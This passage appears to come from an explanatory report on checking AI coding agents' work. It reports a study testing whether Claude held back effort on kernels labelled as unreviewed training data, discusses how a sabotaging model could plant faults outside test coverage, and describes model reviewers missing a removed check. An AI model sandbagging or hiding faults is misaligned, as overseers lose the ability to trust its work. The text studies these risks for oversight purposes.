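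An early run with a 20-minute limit seemed to support the accusation. The pass rate for kernels fell from 0.92 with the plain task to 0.69 when the agent was told that its code was training data and nobody would review it. In a larger rerun, the gap shrank to 7%, with a confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. The time limit in the early run had also cut off 39% of the unreviewed sessions, compared with 5% of the plain ones. Of seven interrupted sessions that had saved a kernel, five passed.

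With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten kernels passed under every description, and Claude repaired the training script in all 162 sessions. The unreviewed kernel sessions took 25% longer and used 22% more turns. An agent that was holding back would more likely do less work, so these results give little support to the accusation that Claude was holding back. Du suggests that Claude may have spent the extra time checking its work, but does not settle on a cause.

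The results don't rule out subtler damage, because random inputs are a weak test of a kernel. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 kernels that another system's tests had accepted and found 39.5% of them broken. Some such kernels fail when the input size changes. A model trying to sabotage the work would have reason to put a fault in behavior the tests don't cover, which would leave the pass rate unchanged.

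The study also covers only two tasks, both in machine learning, so the extra effort could be a reaction to any added context rather than to model development in particular. The repair task was too easy to reveal a difference in quality. KIberblick notes that the first version tested Claude Opus 5.5 but not Fable 5.2, the model whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had limited in training. Because the harness ignored the agents' reports, the study did not measure whether Claude described its work honestly.

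### What the checks cost and where reviewers help

Someone has to write the conditions for each new kind of task. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that a system can't work out a postcondition from the command alone. A language model correctly filled in Orzechowski and colleagues' two templates for all 112 goals, but those goals followed a fixed pattern. Writing them is easiest to justify for tasks that recur. For a single bug, such as the one in the date parser, one new test and a careful look at the diff may be enough.

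Deterministic checks also miss requirements that depend on the user. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scores these separately from correctness. Its simulated users include a student who needs an explanation and a shop owner who can't install software. Programs check the requirements that can be tested by running something, and language models judge the others, such as whether an explanation covers the actual fault. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, satisfied both the task and the user in 48 of 100 sessions. The rate is low partly because the researchers looked for tasks that a reference model could solve without the user's requirements but not with them.

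Model reviewers can also miss errors. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes an experiment in which agents reviewed a finished reorganisation of real code. The researchers had removed one of the program's own checks, and a hidden test failed until the reviewer restored it. Reviewers restored the check in all 36 sessions where the code had only moved to new files. In a rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions and often approved the work as complete. They restored it in all 11 sessions on a rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule. A visible counterpart for each old check may therefore help reviewers, although the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

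Jarmak recommends giving each kind of fault to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. Compilers and tests should handle whatever has a definite answer, and a model can compare the report's claims with the log. People can then concentrate on whether the list of conditions is complete, whether the code is good enough to maintain, and what the developer wanted. Much of that is quicker to settle before the agent starts, since a question about American invoices takes a minute to answer, while a wrong parser may go unnoticed for days. If a reviewer finds a gap afterwards, they can add a test for it so that nobody has to look for the same fault in the next version.
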